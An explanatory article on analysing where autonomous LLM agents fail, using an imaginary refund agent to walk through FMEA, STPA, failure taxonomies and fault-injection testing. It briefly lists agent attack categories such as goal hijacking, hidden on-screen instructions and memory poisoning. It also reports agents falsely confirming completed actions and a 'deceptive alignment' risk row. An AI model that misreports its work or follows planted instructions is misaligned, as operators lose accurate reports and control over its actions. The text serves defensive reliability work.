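# Failure-boundary analysis for autonomous agent systems: malformed inputs, excessive authority, unreliable evidence and recovery failure

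## What is a failure boundary, and how does an autonomous agent work?

An autonomous agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out the actions, so the model's output can change a file, place an order or move money. Failure-boundary analysis examines the conditions under which such a system stops working correctly or safely, what it does then, and what design keeps the damage small. The term describes a combination of practices from safety engineering, software testing and computer security, not a single standardised method.

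An imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, for reading order records, searching the shop's refund policy, issuing refunds and sending email. The shop has authorised it to refund up to $200, and larger claims go to a member of staff. Researchers test agents in a similar setting called τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent talks with customers and then changes bookings, processes cancellations and issues refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

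### One cycle of the agent

A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The runtime combines the standing instructions (including the $200 limit), a description of each tool, and the customer's message into one text. This text, called the context, is the model's only input when it chooses what to do next. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "read order 1182". The runtime executes any tool call, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The refund agent needs perhaps four tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where a single request can set off hundreds of them.

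The run ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message instead. Bolin explains that in Codex, this message signals that the work is over. The basic loop doesn't check the message against the outside world, so a message confirming the $60 refund ends the run whether or not the money moved.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same cycle in symbols. At step t, the agent receives an observation o(t) and adds it to the context H(t). The model then samples an action a(t) from a probability distribution π(· | H(t)). The same context can therefore produce a different action on another run. Because the distribution depends on H(t), a rule that has dropped out of the context no longer affects the next action unless the model learned something similar in training.

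Failures can start at several points in this cycle. Bad input arrives with the tool results, since the runtime appends a truncated order record in the same way as a complete one. Authority matters when the runtime executes a request, because the tool and its credentials determine what the request can do. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies; tools from other sources must enforce their own limits.

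Tool results are also the agent's evidence. The model's only information about the payment system is the text that comes back, and a status of "success" describes only the payment database. Memory becomes a problem because the context has a maximum size. When a conversation outgrows it, the runtime replaces the history with a shorter version (compaction), and Ying and colleagues point out that a summary can keep the task and its progress but omit the prohibitions. Recovery begins when a call returns an error or nothing at all, and the agent must decide on the next pass through the cycle whether to repeat it.

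### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

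Suppose the shop's order service has a bug that cuts long records short. The bug is a fault, and it stays dormant until a customer with a long record contacts the shop. The agent's context then holds an order history without its last line, which recorded an earlier refund. This incomplete context is an error. If the customer only wants a delivery date, the error does no harm and disappears when the conversation ends. It leads to a failure if the agent pays the refund a second time.

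Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires judgment. An engineer could blame the double refund on the order service, or on the payment tool for not checking for earlier refunds. They would call the missing check a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows an external fault to cause harm. The labels also depend on where the engineer draws the system's boundary. Truncation is a failure of the order service and, from the agent's side, an external fault. A system can also fail while following its rules. If the policy text mistakenly omits an exclusion for gift cards and the agent refunds one, the system has still failed, and the fault is in the specification.

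### Where the boundary lies

The failure boundary separates the operating conditions in which the system meets its requirements from those in which it does not. The dimensions of this space are the conditions that can vary, such as the length of the conversation, the customer's phrasing, the share of tool calls that fail, and the completeness of the records.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gives a three-dimensional version of the failure boundary for agents. R(k, ε, λ) is the probability, averaged over tasks, that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated runs, where ε measures how heavily the tester has reworded the instructions and λ measures how often tool calls go wrong. The critical threshold is the point at which R drops below some acceptable level θ. In three dimensions, the points where R equals θ generally form a surface, and a system can cross it through small increases in k, ε and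 λ together.

Repetition is one of the dimensions because agents are inconsistent. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 12.5% of the model-task pairs the model succeeded every time, and in 65.0% it failed every time. In the remaining 22.5% the results varied between runs even though the instructions were the same, so those pairs have no sharp boundary between success and failure.

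A success rate alone doesn't distinguish predictable failures from random ones. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and never on the rest has a 90% success rate, and it will complete any of the remaining tasks ten times in a row. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time on every task has the same success rate, but only a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of completing a task ten times in a row. The shop could send the first agent's bad cases elsewhere, but it can't do this for the second agent because it can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

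Researchers who test self-driving cars encountered this problem earlier, under other names. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) calls the search for the boundary "critical boundary estimation" and defines the boundary with a function that equals 1 where the system meets its requirement and 0 elsewhere. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) consider such a sharp line unrealistic, because parts of a simulated street vary at random and a neural network can react very differently to two nearly identical inputs. They define unsafe regions by proportion, so a region is "5%-unsafe" if more than 5% of the inputs in it lead to a violation. Given results like Lee's, this is the better definition for agents too.

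The 5% is a choice that Sharifi and colleagues leave to experts in the application. The refund desk therefore has a separate boundary for each requirement. The shop might accept conditions in which the agent hands one case in ten to staff, but it would hardly accept one payment in ten going to the wrong person.

The boundary is also a property of the whole system, not just the model. In an example from the same study, a car's object detector mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and the car stops, so the mistake causes no hazard. Similarly, an agent that requests a $450 refund does no damage if the payment service rejects the request.

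Designers often state an operational envelope, which *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describes as the conditions under which they expect a system to operate safely. The envelope describes what designers intend, and the failure boundary may well lie inside it. The proceedings give the example of robotaxis that stopped on roads and streetcar tracks in conditions their makers had designed them for.

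"Boundary" can also mean an architectural interface, a place where data or commands pass from one part to another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers to agents by five such boundaries: user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and system and environment. The truncated order record crosses the interface between tool and agent whenever the bug is active. Whether the system then crosses its failure boundary depends on what the customer wants and whether anything downstream checks for duplicate payments.

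### What the agent can do and what it may do

Many requirements on an agent are prohibitions, and Ying and colleagues provide a notation for them. Let s be the current state of the system and its surroundings. Exec(s) is the set of actions the agent can execute in that state, and Auth(s) is the set its operator has authorised. The agent's excess authority is the difference, Exec(s) \ Auth(s), which contains every action the agent can execute but its operator has not authorised.

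If the payment service rejects anything above $200, a $450 refund is not in Exec(s), and the agent cannot break the limit through that service. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the $450 refund is executable but not authorised, so it is in the difference between the two sets. The sets change with the state. For example, a $60 refund for the kettle is authorised until the agent has paid it and forbidden afterwards. The sets also depend on the operator. In the customer-refund task that Ying and colleagues built, the agent is not allowed to transfer the money at all.

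They count an action as a violation, which they call loss of control, when it lies outside Auth(s), it changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden plans in the model's reasoning and blocked attempts do not count. This makes grading auditable, because a tester can read the effect from the environment's records without guessing at motives. However, an agent that tries the $450 refund every day and is always blocked gets the same score as one that never tries, so a careful tester will keep a separate tally of blocked attempts.

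### Sorting the outcomes

A run of the refund agent can end in five ways that matter to the shop.

| Outcome | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Correct result | The customer receives $60 once, or a refusal if the policy requires one |
| Honest failure | The agent cannot read the order, reports this and passes the case to staff |
| Silent failure | No money moves, but the email confirms a refund |
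| Unauthorised effect | The agent pays out $450 |
| Unknown effect | The payment request times out, and nobody establishes whether the money left |

A run can fit two rows of the table. The $450 may be exactly what the customer was owed, and the customer may be delighted. It is therefore sensible to check first for an unauthorised effect, then for an unresolved one, and only then to grade the result and the message. The term "silent failure" needs care because Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers no output at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

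He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, give an airline example of a silent failure. They suppressed a change to a reservation but let the tool return a success status. In one run, the agent told the customer that the flight had changed and only then read the reservation, which was unchanged. The message looks just like one from a successful run, and only the reservation record shows the difference.

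Counting silent and honest failures separately matters most when agents have similar success rates. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tool calls in tests of four agents and graded the final answers against known facts. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of these runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but Haiku asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek. This difference matters because staff can pick up a case that the agent reports as unfinished, but are unlikely to check one that it reports as done.

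However, grading only an agent's answers doesn't measure whether it stayed within its authority. Grading only its effects can miss whether it was useful. Ying and colleagues grade effects and put a completed task and a correctly reported block in the same "safe" class, so an agent that hands every case to staff could get a perfect score. Averaging all the measures together doesn't fix these problems. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

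Unknown effects are an old problem in distributed computing. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* calls a timeout an "indefinite error" because the operation may never have arrived, may have happened without an acknowledgement, or may still be under way and take effect minutes later. Jepsen, a tool for testing databases, labels a completed operation "ok", a definite failure "fail", and an operation that may or may not have happened "info", according to its documentation on cljdoc.

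Agent tests need a label like that because simpler scoring methods reward the wrong behaviour. As *RetryBench* (2026) points out, a test that counts only duplicate actions favours an agent that never resolves anything, even when a safe retry is available, while one that counts only successful endings gives full marks to an agent that repeated a payment blindly and got lucky. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a rule that an agent should not repeat an irreversible action if it cannot confirm that the earlier attempt had no effect. It should instead escalate to a human or report the operation as uncertain. At the refund desk, the agent would tell the customer that the shop is still checking the payment and leave the case open until somebody has looked at it.

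## How do you list the ways an agent system can fail?

Most tests look for failures that somebody has already thought of, so failure-boundary analysis usually begins with a list of possible failures. Safety engineers have two well-known methods for making one. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the losses the owner wants to avoid. An engineer can also start from the general lists of agent failures published by companies and research groups.

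### Going through the parts

FMEA is the older method. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses it to decide what to watch in a running agent, and cites a procedure that the US Department of Defense issued in 1980. In *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, Shefa and Topcu (2025) divide FMEA into six steps. The analyst lists the system's functions, then the ways each part could fail to do its job, which are called failure modes. The analyst then finds the cause of each failure mode and traces its effects, first locally and then on the whole system. The last two steps are to score the risks and propose remedies. Many FMEA worksheets also have a column for existing checks.

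For the refund agent, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order records | The record arrives without its last line | A bug cuts long records short | The agent misses an earlier refund and pays again | None |
| Policy search | The search returns last year's policy | Nobody removed the old page | The agent refuses a refund that the shop owes | Customer complaints |
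| Model and context | The $200 limit disappears from the context | A summary of a long conversation omits it | The agent requests a $450 refund | None, unless the payment service enforces the limit |
| Refund tool | The request times out after the money has left | The network is slow | The agent repeats the request and pays twice | None |
| Email tool | The message goes to the wrong customer | Two customers have the same name | A stranger receives someone's order details | None |
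| Staff queue | Nobody picks up the case | No one works at weekends | The customer hears nothing | Weekly report of open cases |

Two rows end in a double payment, although their causes are unrelated. A single check in the payment service that rejects a second refund for the same item would prevent both.

The last row is about people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and includes human and organisational causes, such as unclear escalation paths, because they affect whether anyone notices and contains a technical failure. It also links each failure mode to an observable signal, which for the staff queue could be the age of the oldest open case.

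The model is the hardest part to analyse in this way. Shefa and Topcu's example of a part is a bearing, which can crack or break. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for a language model, which could request almost any refund at any point in a conversation. An analyst can partly solve this by describing failures at the model's output (the wrong tool, the wrong amount, no call at all) and leaving the cause open until tests provide evidence.

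### Scoring the rows

A full worksheet can be long, so analysts rank its rows. They usually give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how likely the failure is, and detection (D) how hard the failure is to notice. The product S × O × D is the risk priority number, and analysts address the rows with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the shop scores the misdirected email 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 216. It scores the outdated policy 6 on all three scales, which also gives 216. The two failures therefore rank as equally urgent, even though one is a routine mistake and the other is a privacy breach that the shop would probably never notice.

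Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. A 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them treats it as twice as bad. A failure that would ruin the shop (10 × 2 × 5 = 100) can rank below a nuisance (3 × 7 × 5 = 105). The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so ties are common. Small disagreements also have large effects. If a second analyst gives the misdirected email a 4 for occurrence instead of a 3, its number rises from 216 to 288.

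These scores come from people's judgment, and for agents there is often little data to correct it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes an example row for "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides aims that differ from those of its developers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the row deserves significant investment. This may be right, but the conclusion comes almost entirely from the severity and the difficulty of detection, since "low but non-zero" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

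Published severity ratings have the same weakness. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rate 12 types of agent failure by the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent has and how easily people can detect the problem beforehand. They describe the ratings as their own illustrations, which nobody has validated. Five types are "critical" and the other seven "high", so the ratings do little to separate them. A loop that makes 10,000 unintended tool calls gets the same rating as an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. At the refund desk, the loop might cost the shop a modest amount, while the other failure leaves customers without their refunds after an email telling them they have been paid.

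It is safer for the shop to rate severity itself and sort by that first, using the other two scores only to order rows of similar severity. This keeps a rare disaster from being ranked below common annoyances.

### Starting from the losses

Both double payments in the worksheet begin with a failure in one part, but the shop can also pay twice when nothing is broken. On Monday morning, a member of staff refunds the kettle by hand. The order service is designed to add manual refunds to its records overnight. At noon the customer writes again, and the agent reads the order, finds no refund and pays $60, well within its limit. An analyst who checks the parts one at a time could easily miss this, because each one worked as intended.

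STPA is meant to catch such cases. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working as designed.

The analyst first lists losses, such as the shop paying money it doesn't owe, a customer not receiving money they are owed, or private details reaching a stranger. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. For example, the agent may be working from an out-of-date record. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. At the refund desk, the shop instructs the agent, the agent sends requests to the payment service, and the service returns a status.

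Each instruction or request in the diagram is a control action. The analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways, and the harmful cases are known as unsafe control actions. Here are the answers for two of the agent's actions:

| | Issue a refund | Hand the case to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A customer who is owed $60 receives nothing | The agent settles a $450 claim itself |
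| Given | The shop has already paid, or owes nothing | Trivial cases fill the queue and staff overlook a serious one |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before it has read the order | The agent pays first and asks staff afterwards |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because a single payment has no duration | The agent takes the case back before staff have decided |

Monday's double payment appears in the second row, under "Issue a refund". A payment belongs there if it could be harmful, even if no part is faulty.

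Finally, the analyst turns each unsafe control action into a safety constraint. "Duplicate refunds should be avoided" is a poor constraint because it doesn't specify who must act or what testers can measure. A better one is "The payment service shall reject a refund for any item that the agent or a member of staff has already refunded." To enforce this, the payment service needs to know about manual refunds straight away, a requirement the FMEA worksheet didn't reveal.

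The method can also expose a weakness in the limit itself. A customer could split a $450 claim into three claims of $150, and the agent could pay each one without exceeding the $200 limit. The third payment is harmful only because of the first two, so the limit has to apply to the total for an order.

However, STPA takes a lot of work. The agent at the refund desk has five control actions (its four tools and the handover to staff), which gives 20 questions before the analyst has considered what staff or the payment service might do. Tetteh and colleagues regard this effort as the main obstacle to wider use. The analysis also depends on the losses listed at the start. If the shop leaves out privacy, the questions about the email tool may not reveal the misdirected message. STPA doesn't rank its results, so the shop still has to decide what to fix first.

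Researchers have applied the method to agents, including a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026). Shefa and Topcu prefer to find interactions by simulating how a failure spreads. In their example, a power grid's substations are supposed to operate independently, but when one shuts down, its load moves to its neighbours, which overload and fail in turn. The refund desk has a similar hidden connection. If the order service goes down, the agent may send every case to staff, and the $450 claims will wait behind hundreds of small ones. Simulating this requires a description of how each component behaves when it fails, which is much easier to write for a substation than for a language model.

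### Lists that others have made

In April 2025, Microsoft published a *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, first catalogued failures it had found in the company's own agents. Other groups at Microsoft then helped refine the catalogue, and the team interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also distinguishes failures unique to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from older problems like hallucination that matter more when a model can act.

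A second version followed in June 2026. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the team calls the first version "largely forward-looking". A year of attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The team added seven categories:

- compromised plugins, tools or prompt templates from outside suppliers
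- goal hijacking, where instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- hidden instructions in images or on the screen, aimed at agents that operate a computer visually
- data planted early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools
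- disclosure of the agent's own tools and internal rules

The testers also found that human approval often provided weak protection.

A red team looks for attacks, so its list centers on them. Six of the new categories involve an attacker or a compromised component, and the seventh, disclosure, matters mainly because it helps attackers. But a truncated record or a slow network can cause a failure without an attacker. A shop that tested only for the new categories would miss both double payments in the FMEA worksheet.

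Security specialists also wrote the best-known short list. OWASP, a non-profit community that has long published rankings of software vulnerabilities, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and that edition is still current. OWASP (2025) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts and practitioners. The ten entries are:

1. goal hijacking
2. tool misuse
3. abuse of identity and privileges
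4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. poisoning of memory and context
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the list responds to real incidents, and they name an example for six of the ten entries. Cascading failures, the entry most directly about interactions, is one of the four without an example.

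OWASP has since tried a more systematic approach for a companion list on language model applications in general. For the September 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared the experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who also reviewed the agentic list, reported that the ranking and the incidents agreed most clearly on "excessive agency", which is close to what Ying and colleagues call excess authority and is now third on the companion list. The agentic list predates the comparison with incidents, so its order reflects expert opinion more than measured frequency.

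*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead provides a taxonomy for labelling completed runs consistently. Annotators give each unsafe run three labels: one of 18 risk sources, one of 21 failure modes and one of 11 kinds of real-world harm. Fifteen of the failure modes concern behaviour, such as exceeding the scope of a task, and six concern what the agent writes or reports. Annotators must base the failure mode on observable actions, tool calls or outputs, not inferred motives.

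Labeling risk source, failure mode and harm separately prevents some common mistakes. If an attacker plants a false instruction and the agent checks and rejects it, the run has a risk source but no failure. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment and the payment service blocks it, the run can have a failure mode but no harm.

In one scenario, a record includes a vendor's claim that the finance department has approved a transfer, and the claim is marked "unverified". When the agent summarizes its long context, it drops the word "unverified", and a later step releases the money. The faulty summary is labeled as the risk source, and the harm as financial and legal. The two failure modes are misrepresenting the status of the approval and acting on unvalidated information.

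### Overlaps and omissions

When a run fits several labels, annotators have to choose one. *AgentDoG2* tells them to pick the most specific initial violation as the primary failure mode. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives ten failure modes from failed runs and earlier lists, and selects the failure whose later consequences best explain the bad outcome, even if something else went wrong first. Two teams could therefore apply these rules correctly to the same runs and report different "most common" failures.

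The truncated order record shows how easily this happens. Under the scheme of Bi and colleagues, the second refund could be labelled "insufficient context", because the line about the earlier refund never reached the model. If the customer had mentioned that refund at the start of the conversation, "context miss" would fit too, since the agent overlooked it. An annotator using *AgentDoG2* might choose improper tool use, but failing to validate a result counts only if the agent had a duty to check it or could see conflicting evidence. If neither was true, it is unclear whether the agent did anything wrong, even though the shop lost $60, so a taxonomy of the agent's behaviour can miss failures of the system around it.

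Microsoft's new categories overlap as well. A malicious tool description on an MCP server fits both the supply-chain category and the one for abuse of MCP and plugins. This overlap matters when someone counts incidents by category, but not when a team uses the list to think of tests, since the team will test for the problem either way.

In *AgentDoG2*, two people reviewed the labels on each of 1,000 runs, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. They changed 73 of the failure-mode labels, so the reported agreement of 92.7% is the share of original labels that matched the final ones. It doesn't measure how often two people working independently would choose the same label out of 21.

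Language models are worse at the same job. Bi and colleagues gave failed runs to several models and asked for the type of failure. The best model, GPT-5.1, was right in only 18.15% of cases. Their own tool, which breaks a run into a graph of steps and checks for each failure mode separately, was between 28% and 54% accurate on a dataset of deliberately injected failures. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and newer models may do better, but automatic tallies of failure types still need to be checked against human labels.

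Interactions are harder to cover than single failures. *AgentDoG2* has a label for actions that are acceptable one by one but break a rule in combination, and the split $450 claim would probably fit it. OWASP has an entry for cascading failures. From these labels, an engineer can learn that interactions matter, but not which ones are dangerous in a particular system. The six parts in the FMEA worksheet already form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and the control structure from STPA is a better guide to which of them to examine.

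Published lists are therefore most useful for checking an analysis the engineer has already done. Microsoft recommends asking, for each category, whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. The question about conditions connects a general list to the failure boundary, because the answer gives conditions that somebody can test.

### Using a language model to write the first draft

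Working through every combination of part, action and question is tedious, but a language model can do some of the work. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews such tools for FMEA. They speed up the writing and suggest failure modes that engineers might not have considered, but their scores for severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent. A person still has to check the results, especially if the team plans to multiply those scores together.

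Tetteh and colleagues built a tool for STPA that limits what the model can skip. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and question. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why the question doesn't apply. Further checks flag vague constraints, unfamiliar safety standards and exaggerated confidence.

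The analysis is therefore only as complete as the control structure, which the model itself drew. If the model leaves out the refunds that staff can issue by hand, the software creates no slots for them and the analysis misses Monday's double payment. The results also vary widely between models. Tetteh and colleagues tested five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a controller for landing drones. With the same settings and instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183.

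They then applied STPA to the tool itself, because they considered a faulty hazard analysis a hazard too. The controllers in this analysis included the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call. They identified unsafe situations including an unlogged model call, a report emailed with errors unresolved, and a doctored system description that influences the results. From these they derived eight rules for running such a tool, in addition to 21 rules for writing the analysis.

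To test whether a model could find these rules by itself, they had the tool analyse its own description and searched the output for wording that matched each rule. The combined output of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched all eight running rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules. The combined output of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched three running rules and 12 writing rules. The Claude models also matched all eight running rules when they analysed an unrelated code-review tool, whose description did not mention logging, fixed model versions or malicious instructions. The second test is more convincing because the rules came from the tool used in the first.

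Tetteh and colleagues counted matches by keyword search, which they acknowledge is a weakness because it can miss a paraphrase or reward a long answer. The weaker pair's output matched four of the eight running rules when the pair received a 66-word description of the tool, and all eight when it received a 490-word description of the same components. The pair also matched six of these rules when it received no rules, but only three when it received the full set. An earlier experiment had suggested that more rules led to more matches, but this effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

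The evidence is better that specific instructions improve a draft. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or skipped questions, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Answers averaged 1.03 without rules, 1.05 with general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 writing rules. Combining models added less. On the tool's own description, four models together matched no more rules than Claude Sonnet 4 did alone.

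No practising safety engineers have independently scored these analyses, so it is unknown how many of the 183 unsafe control actions describe real dangers, or how many dangers are missing from all the drafts. The shop could reasonably use a capable model to add to its list, but someone who knows the refund desk should choose the losses, correct the control structure and decide how severe each failure would be.

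## How do you find the boundary by testing, and how sure can you be?

The refund desk's worksheet includes a payment request that times out after the money has left. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between agents, explains that waiting for such faults to happen rarely works, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce in a live system. Testers therefore cause the fault themselves and watch what follows, a method called fault injection. Engineers used it on hardware and operating systems long before they used it on agents.

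### A test, step by step

The tester starts with a requirement that a run either meets or violates, such as "the customer receives at most one refund per item." "The agent copes with payment problems" is too vague. The tester then chooses a condition to vary, in this case the share of refund requests for which the money goes out but the confirmation gets lost.

Next, the tester needs a test oracle, the independent record or rule that decides whether a run succeeded. For this requirement, the oracle can be a query that counts the kettle refunds in the payment database. The agent's email to the customer isn't a suitable oracle because it may read the same after a silent failure. Gupta's benchmark, ReliabilityBench, uses such independent oracles. After a flight-booking task, a program checks that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. The same check works for any paraphrase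 of the task, since the database should end in the same state even if the agent takes different steps.

Before injecting faults, the tester runs the task without them. If the agent can't refund a kettle under normal conditions, its failure after a lost confirmation reveals little about the effect of lost confirmations. He and colleagues injected faults only into tasks that the same agent had already solved without them. This makes the failures easier to interpret, but the results exclude the tasks that the agent finds hardest.

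Kaynar and colleagues inject a fault at a known point by naming a tool and part of a request, and the fault occurs on the first call that matches. They also specify what happens when the agent retries. A locked database becomes available with a probability of one half, while a missing file stays missing. An agent that simply retries will do well against the first fault and badly against the second, so a test with only temporary faults would overstate how well it recovers.

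The tester also needs a record of where each fault acted. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step in the execution trace, the log of everything the agents did. This record must be hidden from any person or model whose diagnosis is being tested. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) therefore removes the markers from its 275 traces and keeps the answers in a separate file.

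Finally, the tester repeats the run many times and raises the intensity until the requirement fails. Here are imaginary results for the refund desk:

| Confirmations lost | Runs with a double refund |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 3 of 100 |
| 40% | 9 of 100 |

If the shop tolerates double refunds in at most 1% of runs, the boundary seems to lie between 10% and 20%, but a hundred runs per row are too few to confirm this.

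Software companies run similar experiments on live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) lists its principles: form a hypothesis about the system's steady state, vary real-world events, experiment in production and automate the experiments. An agent that moves money should pass its tests on a copy of the system before anyone considers testing it in production.

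### Faults that never take effect

An injected fault doesn't always affect the agent. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Their truncation fault was triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of these it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If the agent succeeds in either kind of run, the score counts it as surviving a fault that had no effect.

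The problem grows when faults occur at random. At ReliabilityBench's "medium" setting, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of going wrong. A refund agent that makes four calls would have no faults in 46% of its runs (0.825 to the fourth power), while an agent that makes 20 calls would have none in only 2%. Comparing the two at the same setting would partly measure how many calls each one makes.

One remedy is to check the trace after each run and discard the runs in which the fault never fired, as the code in IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* does. But this can discard successes that the agent earned. For example, a careful agent might look up earlier refunds, find that the shop owes nothing, and never make the payment call that the tester has broken. It is better to report two rates, one for all runs and one for the runs in which the fault took effect.

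### Choosing which conditions to test

The table of lost confirmations is a one-factor sweep, in which the tester changes one condition and holds the rest constant. Sweeps need relatively few tests and are easy to read, but they miss interactions between conditions. The refund agent might handle lost confirmations in short conversations, and long conversations when no confirmation is lost. It might still pay twice when a confirmation is lost in a long conversation, because a summary has dropped the first payment attempt.

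A factorial design tests combinations of conditions. Three conversation lengths and four loss rates give 12 combinations, or 1,200 runs at 100 runs each. A third condition with three levels raises this to 3,600. The extra runs can reveal that one condition's effect depends on another. For example, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature of two models, a setting that controls how random their output is. High temperatures lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's, so results from either model alone would have been misleading for the other.

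Adaptive search saves runs by using earlier results to choose the next test. When only one condition varies, the tester can keep halving the interval that seems to contain the boundary. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for several conditions. Its main case was a neural network that finds runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images, and the search varied the aircraft's approach angle and distance from the runway.

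After each batch of tests, the method fits a statistical model called a surrogate. For any untested condition x, the surrogate predicts the probability of failure, f(x), and how uncertain this prediction is. The method then picks three new tests:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, so that the search doesn't overlook a whole region
- one near the suspected boundary, where f(x) is close to one half and the product f(x)(1 − f(x)) is therefore largest
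- one inside a region where the surrogate predicts failure, chosen with a preference for conditions that are common in operation

Because the search is designed to find failures, its tests fail much more often than the system does in normal use. Moss and colleagues correct for this by giving each test a weight w = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how likely condition x is in operation and q(x) is how likely the search was to choose it. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed tests divided by the total weight of all tests.

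Suppose the shop runs 500 tests with long conversations and 500 with short ones, although only 5% of its real conversations are long. The agent fails 50 of the long tests and 5 of the short ones, so the raw failure rate is 5.5%. A long test has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a short one 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the corrected rate is (50 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9)/1,000, or 1.45%. This correction depends on the accuracy of the shop's 5% figure, and it can't account for kinds of conversation that were never tested.

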